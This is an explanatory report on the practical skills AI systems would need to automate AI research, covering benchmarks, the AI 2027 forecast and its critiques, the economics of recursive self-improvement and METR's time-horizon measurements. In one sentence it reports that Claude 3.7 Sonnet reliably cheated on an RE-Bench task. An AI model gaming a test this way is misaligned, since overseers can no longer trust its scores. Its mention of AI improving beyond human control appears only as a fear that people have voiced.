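# Practical skills AI systems need to automate research and change the economy

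## What benchmark scores leave out

Self-training AI means AI systems that do the research and engineering that people now do to build the next generation of AI. (In machine learning, the term also has an older, narrower meaning, in which a model learns from labels it generated itself.) A system that speeds up AI research helps produce a better system, which speeds up the research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Fortune (2026) reports hopes that such systems might find new ways to make AI follow human intentions, and fears that they might set off an "intelligence explosion" and improve beyond people's ability to control them. OpenAI openly aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

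The systems that would do this work are agents, which are language models that act in steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. An agent issues a command, reads the result, chooses the next command, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so people can compare systems.

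Much of the argument about self-training AI depends on the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks, both of which are common in AI research. A verifiable task has a result that a program can score against a fixed measure. For example, a computer can check "Make this function run twice as fast without changing its output" by timing the function and comparing the outputs. In an open-ended task, the worker must also decide what counts as success and when to change course. An example is "Find out why our last model got worse at long documents, and do something about it." The fault may lie in the data, the training method or the test that showed the decline, and nobody can write the scoring program beforehand.

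### The research loop

To say how much of AI research a machine can do, one needs a list of what the research consists of. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is far too broad for this purpose: one of the tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything a programmer does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore drew up a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with over sixty tasks in six phases. One task from each phase gives the idea:

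- Decide: choose which experiment to run next.
- Design: write the specification for that experiment.
- Build: write the code for it.
- Run: watch the training run while it is going, catch a fault, and bring the run back on course.
- Analyse: work out from the results whether the change helped.
- Communicate: write a memo with the main findings for colleagues.

The memo then informs the next decision, and the loop starts again. In AI research, unlike in other fields, the loop can produce a better AI system to do the next round of work.

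Epoch also rated every task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0 the AI adds nothing, at 3 it does large parts of the task under close human direction, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch admits that the ratings are subjective and that the list describes how people do research now. Future systems may work differently and may not need memos, for example. Still, the list is concrete enough to be useful, and OpenAI has since used it to categorize how its own researchers use agents.

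The phases depend on one another. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI described a similar cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. Implementing hypotheses took longer than thinking of them, but the work needed both. Mistakes also carry over from one phase to the next. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific work up to June 2026, describes generated code that runs without error but implements the wrong algorithm. An agent that is excellent at Build but weak at Analyse would pass the result of such code on to the next phase, and the memo would read well despite the error.

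### Saturated tests, unfinished work

The best-known case of a hard test that stopped being hard is FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, which announced a record of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That same month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% early in the year. GPT-5 Pro's 13% comes from the uncorrected problems, so it is not strictly comparable with the 88%,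 but corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

The rest of FrontierMath Tier 4 took three months to solve. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can no longer distinguish between strong systems, but harder mathematics remains. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested whether AI systems could prove or disprove 68 conjectures, all open as of August 2026, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The low score shows that a problem can be hard for AI even when a computer can check the answer.

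Having checkable answers helps a great deal with training. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that five years earlier OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a set of simple word problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Models have improved since then partly because mathematical answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes without waiting for a person to judge them. The same is true of much of programming but not of most office work.

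The strongest AI systems still leave much office work undone. Epoch's staff tried them on their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard they expect of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. That figure is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, not the share of tasks done satisfactorily. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised a November follow-up that covered Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, none of which met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation, and its tasks represent only its own kind of work.

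Other tests of ordinary work support the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, at 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

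The same article includes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. So the size of office tasks cannot be the only reason agents struggle with them. One difference is that an operating system has a clear test, whether it boots, which an agent can run as often as it likes.

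### How a score comes to overstate usefulness

Whoever writes a benchmark task does part of the job before the AI system attempts it. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks that try to represent paid work. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In a typical task, the system plays an account manager at a medical equipment maker and must use the request and a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a prospective client. By February 2026, experts rated the best system's output at least as good as the human professional's in 74% of cases.

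That is impressive, but the test-writer had already decided that the client should get a quote, found the right spreadsheet and left out the wrong ones. A real account manager might phone the client to ask what the equipment is for, whereas in all three benchmarks the system gets one written instruction and submits one set of files. It also doesn't need to know the company's policies or strategy, or whether the client pays late. Brand and Burnham consider this missing context one of the main limits on how realistic such tests are.

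Benchmark scores also leave out the consequences of mistakes. If an AI system quotes a client too low a price in a test, an expert lowers its score, but at a real company the client would now have that price in writing.

Benchmarks also tend to give faster feedback than research does, mainly in mathematics and programming, where an agent can often run a checker, see within moments that an attempt has failed, and try again. In research, a result may come only after a long training run, and it may be ambiguous. Kong and colleagues found that, across scientific work, AI generally does best on structured tasks with an outside check, and much worse on tasks that call for novelty, unstated knowledge of the field or scientific judgment. They also found that AI systems produce plausible results faster than they can verify them.

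One of the three benchmarks, Mercor's APEX-Agents, tries to include some of the mess of real work. It gives the system a file store with duplicates and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. The best score in February was 30%. The gap between that and GDPval's 74% reveals very little about the effect of the mess, because Mercor also refined the tasks to be hard for models and the two benchmarks use different grading.

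Another worry is that developers may train models on the test, which Hong and colleagues compare to a school teaching its pupils to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. They add that benchmark designers often design tasks to distinguish new models from older ones rather than to compare models with human workers.

A score can also understate what a model can do. Brand and Burnham suspect that clumsy scaffolds held the models back on some of these tests. The first runs of the Remote Labor Index had a one-hour limit and few of the relevant programs installed. In APEX-Agents, the model has to manage 79 separate tools, many of which only wrap software it could probably use better directly. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful as their scores rise, but they doubt that a perfect score would mean the end of the occupation. They guess that people would spend less time carrying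 out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

### The bottleneck formula

How much faster would the whole job go if AI took over only the part it is good at? There is a standard formula for this, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is the factor by which that share gets faster. If the whole job originally takes one unit of time, the part AI does not touch still takes 1 − s, and the other part drops from s to s/k. The new total is 1 − s + s/k, so the overall speedup is 1/(1 − s + s/k).

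If a researcher works forty hours a week and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster (s = 0.8, k = 10), those thirty-two hours shrink to 3.2. The other eight hours stay the same, so the week's work now takes 11.2 hours. The speed-up is 40/11.2, or about 3.6, which is large but well below ten. Even if the AI did its part instantly (infinite k), the eight hours would remain and the speed-up would be 5.

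Those eight hours become the bottleneck once the other steps get faster. They used to be a fifth of the week and are now over 70% of it. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort and holding back further progress. It adds that computing power is another limit.

When AI trains its successors, each generation increases k, the factor by which AI speeds up the tasks it can do. But if those tasks still account for only 0.8 of the original working time, a share called s, the overall speed-up can never exceed a factor of 5. Raising k from 10 to 100 increases the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while raising s from 0.8 to 0.95, with k still at 10, increases it to 6.9. Past a certain point, making AI passable at tasks it cannot yet do speeds up the work more than making it brilliant at the ones it can.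 A benchmark that covers only tasks AI can already do will miss that gain.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice the mix changes. If writing code takes almost no effort, researchers will write more of it and run experiments that used to be too much trouble, so they may gain more than the formula implies. OpenAI reports that the mix of work its researchers hand to agents is already changing. AI can also add work that it doesn't speed up, such as checking its output. If our researcher must spend four hours a week on this, the week's work takes 15.2 hours and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. The formula also assumes that steps happen one after another, while a real laboratory does many things at once. The formula is more useful for finding what limits the speed-up than for predicting its size.

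### The practical skills

What would an AI system have to be able to do before the remaining tasks moved to the fast side of the formula?

To automate research and change the economy, an AI system would have to finish long pieces of work. The usual measure of this is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, typically 50%. The system would also need to be reliable, succeeding repeatedly at the same kind of task. If an assistant is right four times out of five but gives no sign of which answer is wrong, somebody has to check all five.

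Research judgment is the ability to choose which questions, experiments and results deserve effort, and to recognise a dead end. It makes up most of the Decide phase and much of the Analyse phase. Learning on the job is a more ordinary skill. A new employee who hears in January that a dataset is unreliable still knows it in March, without being reminded every morning.

The remaining skills involve dealing with everything outside the task file: people who change their minds or want something other than what they asked for, undocumented old software, and physical things such as laboratory equipment. Benchmarks tend to omit these skills because they are hard to standardise, and some definitions of human-level AI omit them too. For instance, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks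 one can do with a computer. By that definition, Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The article also notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

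## The AI 2027 forecast and the skills it lists as missing

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, become far more capable than people, and automate the whole economy within a year or two. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), an appendix to the scenario, argues that 2027 was a plausible date by listing what agents could not yet do and estimating how many months each missing ability would take to develop.

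Their target was a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, a leading AI company could run thirty times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding work thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition includes writing code for experiments but not coming up with the experiments or ranking them, so it covers Build but not Decide on Epoch's task list. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first such system would also have research judgment at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company, but they did not require it.

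### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches a length that seems sufficient for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that length at ten years of human work on the existing test tasks, because he thought the tests were much easier than real work, while Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Lifland gives more weight to the other method, benchmarks and gaps, which estimates when agents will master a particular test and then adds time for everything the test leaves out.

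The test is RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research-engineering tasks, such as making training code run faster. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because an agent could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median score was 0.12 for people who worked for two hours and 0.66 for people who worked for eight. The best agent in early 2025 scored about 0.6, using a scaffold that made several attempts and kept the best one. The forecasters counted the test as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. They fitted a curve to past scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

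They expected even an agent with this score to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. So they defined a series of milestones, each including all the earlier ones, and estimated the time between them. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also estimated these times. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the agent must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
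|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Software projects that take a person about a month, with 80% success, clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | Changing over 20,000 lines of code in files that total over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without supplied feedback | The same from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
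| Specialised skills | The exact projects that leading AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times as many agents as engineers, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. In the model, the calendar time is shorter because AI speeds up research along the way. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, and Jurkovic by 5.5. The multiplier climbs gradually to these values from little more than 1. Half of AI progress in the model comes from better algorithms and half from growing computing power, so a multiplier of 8.5 speeds up overall progress by a factor of 4.75. Across thousands of simulated runs, the median arrival date was 2028 with Lifland's numbers, 2027 with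 Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The ranges were very wide. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

The estimate for task length has the most data behind it, because METR had already measured how time horizons grow. The other estimates rely more on judgment. For complex codebases, Lifland and Jurkovic noted that saturating RE-Bench requires changing only about 250 lines of code, and guessed how quickly agents would learn to handle much larger projects. They expected agents to gain specialised skills quickly, because it is usually easy for companies to fine-tune a model for their own work.

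The widest disagreement, in months, is over work without supplied feedback. On RE-Bench, an agent can check its score whenever it likes. FutureSearch pointed out that agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, against 3.4 times for human experts, and that much of the agents' performance came from adjusting the starting settings and checking the result. Without a score, an agent has to judge its own work. It may also have to remember what dozens of colleagues want and notice when they change their minds. Lifland guessed that closing this gap would take six months, because an agent capable of month-long projects would already have dealt with many vague subtasks. He was far from sure, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, because progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him and had affected real work less than he would have expected.

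In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters roughly agreed with the date for RE-Bench but expected the remaining progress to take longer. *Comments on AI 2027* raises another objection, that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, so they discover more gaps after closing the ones they listed. Someone replying there conceded that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence, but said it had usually been clearer that earlier benchmarks were far from the goal. The model's only allowance for this problem is the 5.5 months in its row for other gaps, and nobody can check in advance whether that is enough.

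### The criticism and the revisions

The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym. After going through the code as well as the text, titotal found that the simulation did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates for saturation. Lifland answered that the curve had informed these ranges, but titotal doubted that it could have helped him much. The forecasters had guessed where scores would level off, and early scores on such a curve give very little indication of where that will be.

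A larger problem was the shape of the time-horizon trend, which both methods use. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by that point, whatever its starting value. titotal cites a Reddit user who changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

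When run backwards, the model also implied that AI tools had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the 3–30% that Jurkovic himself estimated. The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, attributes this error largely to a bug. For a multiplier that starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the code gave a halfway value of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months. Together with the other corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

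The forecasters kept the ever-faster curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, and that an agent with the skills for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year one. titotal doubts this because short tasks have far more tutorials and examples to learn from. METR's 11 data points could not settle the matter, since titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinite task length and the other only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, but defended their model as better than intuition alone. That fairly justifies building the model, though it gives little reason to trust the dates.

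Most of this criticism does not affect the list of gaps, which does not depend on the shape of a curve. The forecast dates have kept changing. In May 2025, Lifland had already moved his median under the benchmarks-and-gaps method from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly because he took better account of diminishing returns to research. The group published a new model at the end of 2025.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. It later said that the speed-up researchers get from AI is hard to measure, which arguably made the estimate too low. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario dates to March 2027 would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. The update also accounted for the time needed to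 train a model before a better training method brings any benefit, which makes a very fast take-off less likely. Its forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically possible.

### Whether practical skills must come first

Every gap in the table is about software. Even if the superhuman coder arrives roughly on time, an AI system that runs a warehouse or negotiates with a supplier needs skills that the table does not mention. Yet AI 2027 forecasts an automated economy soon after the superhuman coder.

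In the AI 2027 scenario, once AI systems do the research, they can work out how to train the missing skills faster than people would. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, have argued that automating AI research could by itself set off a rapid rise in capabilities. The premise is that a laboratory can produce the missing skills with its own computers, either because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to messy ones or because better methods make the missing skills easy to learn. Jurkovic thought it plausible that training on easily graded tasks would generalise well. FutureSearch was sceptical that human-level planning would come soon without easily obtained feedback.

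Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI systems learn to do real work by being used for it, which takes as long as organisations take to adopt them. They assume that the necessary information exists only in workplaces. For example, no amount of computing inside an AI laboratory will reveal why a particular hospital's billing system rejects valid claims. If that kind of knowledge makes up a large part of most jobs, even a brilliant automated researcher will have to wait for access to it.

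Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett hold that broad deployment matters more than research. Their argument depends on a different premise, that research is a small part of the economy and relies on the rest of it for inputs, above all chips and data. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster model improvement from wider economic effects, which depend on deployment and adoption. It suggests that better capabilities may not remove the obstacles to deployment and adoption as easily as people assume.

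The evidence so far doesn't clearly support either side. Fable 5.2 could build an operating system but fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch's office work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that skills transfer easily. But models have also improved at office work, even though most of them have had no on-the-job experience.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the research loop in a form that measurements could test. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Even fully automated AI research could slow down if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

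Let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Let C be the capabilities of the best AI. In the basic model, progress in A accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage by which new improvements to A come faster when A is already 1% higher, leaving aside any help from AI.
- b is the percentage by which they come faster when C is 1% higher.
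- c is the percentage by which C rises when A rises by 1%.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of *A* is the amount of new improvement divided by *A*. If *A* is 1% higher, new improvements have to arrive more than 1% faster for that rate to go up. If they arrive less than 1% faster, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, and the acceleration fades. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, so AI's contribution, *b* × *c*, has to make up the difference.

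Nobody has measured b directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition:

p × e × c > 1

Here p is the long-run percentage gain in A from 1% more research effort, and e is the percentage gain in effective research effort from a 1% rise in C. On a steady growth path, p equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set p at 1 because A and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For capabilities, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and take C to be the exponential of the score. Based on past models, c is then about 6.5, so doubling A adds about 4.5 points to the index.

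That leaves e, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index therefore has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. That works out to about 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and faster staff speed up only part of the research, as the bottleneck formula would suggest. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating in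 a self-sustaining way, though the feedback is getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The estimate that A triples each year dates from 2024 and covers one stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure and changing nothing else would make p about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which the 9% would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the threshold again. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a July note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration very loose and say that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

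In one version of the model, which bears on the dispute over practical skills, the economists split capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which do the rest of the economy's work. Only the narrow ones enter the condition. AI research could therefore accelerate while most other work changed slowly, and they consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the whole economy. Even an acceleration limited to AI research could be brief, because efficiency gains have limits. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient.

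Another version of the loop includes deployment. Useful AI earns money, which buys the chips and data needed to make better AI. Acceleration then doesn't have to come from research alone, which strengthens the case for broad deployment. AI capabilities seem to have had little effect on the wider economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money, so they have not had to wait for AI to become useful everywhere.

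The two sides disagree most directly about data. One researcher cited in the paper argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, a laboratory may run short of the data it needs to teach broad skills. Others hold that better algorithms mainly get more out of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way narrow progress could quickly become broad. An AI system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning during deployment. A system built on these algorithms would still have to learn a job in the workplace, but it might need far less time to do so.

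## METR's measurements of long and messy tasks

Both methods behind the AI 2027 forecast used METR's measurements of the growth in agents' time horizons. METR devised time horizons because benchmarks saturate quickly and their scores are hard to compare with one another. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts them on a common scale, from a three-second choice between file names to a day of research engineering.

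### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 are self-contained jobs, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules only from sample files. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench tasks.

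METR first timed people. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, had them work in the same environment as the agents, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. It then ran each agent about eight times on each task, counted the successes, and fitted a logistic curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, β averages roughly 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. METR gets the 80% horizon by reading the same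 curve at 80% instead of 50%, and with β at 0.6 this horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### The readings so far

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3 model, from April 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, which changed many of the estimates. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

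Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later time horizons from METR's data file, including about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of early October, METR had not updated the page again.

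The warning is there because METR is running out of hard tasks. To place a 50% horizon at 20 hours, it needs many tasks of about that length on which the agent succeeds about half the time. If the agent succeeds at nearly everything in the set, a handful of results on the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. For most of those tasks, human completion times are estimated rather than measured. Two human attempts at each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

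METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from public models that bears on how much AI could speed up AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

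METR trusts the trend more than the value for any one model, and estimating when agents will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, shows why. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach 167 hours around June 2027. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the model's interval, would delay that only to November 2027, while a doubling time twice as long would delay the June date by well over a year.

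### From half the time to most of the time

Few employers would hand over work to somebody who fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is more useful in practice. A simple model predicts what it should be. Suppose an agent can make a fatal mistake at any point in a task, and the risk is the same for every minute of human work the task contains. The chance of getting through two hours is then the chance of getting through one hour, squared. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed this constant-failure-rate model, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

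p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. On METR's old set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The table adds the values that Metavert gives for the new set.

| Model and task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
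|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old set | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new set | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2, new set | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new set | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min |

Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate implies. On tasks four times as long as the agent's horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 6%, while METR's curve with β at 0.6 gives 23%.

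This is probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for an agent. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, an agent that tried each task six times, as METR's agents now do, would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

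Ord's model may still hold within one kind of task. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour horizon on familiar work and a one-hour horizon on unfamiliar work, and faces equal amounts of both. Its overall 50% horizon would be 2.6 hours. Under Ord's formula, its 80% horizon would be 50 minutes, but the true figure is 38 minutes because the unfamiliar tasks lower the success rate even when they are short. The gap in METR's data is wider, but a greater spread of difficulty would produce a wider gap.

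Running an agent again helps only with tasks it sometimes completes. Anyone who delegates work to an agent therefore needs to know beforehand which tasks it always fails.

The exact figures in the table should be treated with caution, though. The interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR about its limitations, explains that a curve with only two parameters can't fit the short and long tasks separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the agent is no worse at short tasks. This may partly explain why Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but nearly the same 80% horizon.

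Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR has no measurements for success rates that high. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while METR's curve with β at 0.6 gives three minutes. To find out which estimate is closer, METR would need around 300 very different tasks of each length. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if set-up errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score 99%.

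### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by checking the longer tasks, those from HCAST (the set of 97) and RE-Bench, for 16 features of messy work. A task gets one point for each feature it has. In summary, the features are:

- Surroundings: the environment changes by itself, an opponent exploits weak play, several processes or agents need coordinating in real time, or it is hard to tell which changes the agent caused.
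- Mistakes and resources: a resource can run out, the agent can't easily return to the starting point, or an early mistake can permanently lower the score.
- Goals and feedback: the instructions leave out part of how the work will be judged, the result has to be useful in ways nobody spelled out, the agent has no ready way to check its answer, or a program can't do all the scoring.
- The work itself: it comes from real life without simplification, it is unusual in a way that makes it harder, the agent has to find out things it could not know beforehand, or it has to modify its own tools or make itself lastingly better.

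METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. If that held at higher scores, the messiness of a research paper scoring 12 would lower an agent's success rate by about 70 percentage points compared with an average METR task. But this is a guess, because METR had no tasks that messy.

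Agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is the best evidence that agents are not just getting better at tidy work, but it is not very strong, because the whole set of tasks was tidy and a program could score even the messier ones.

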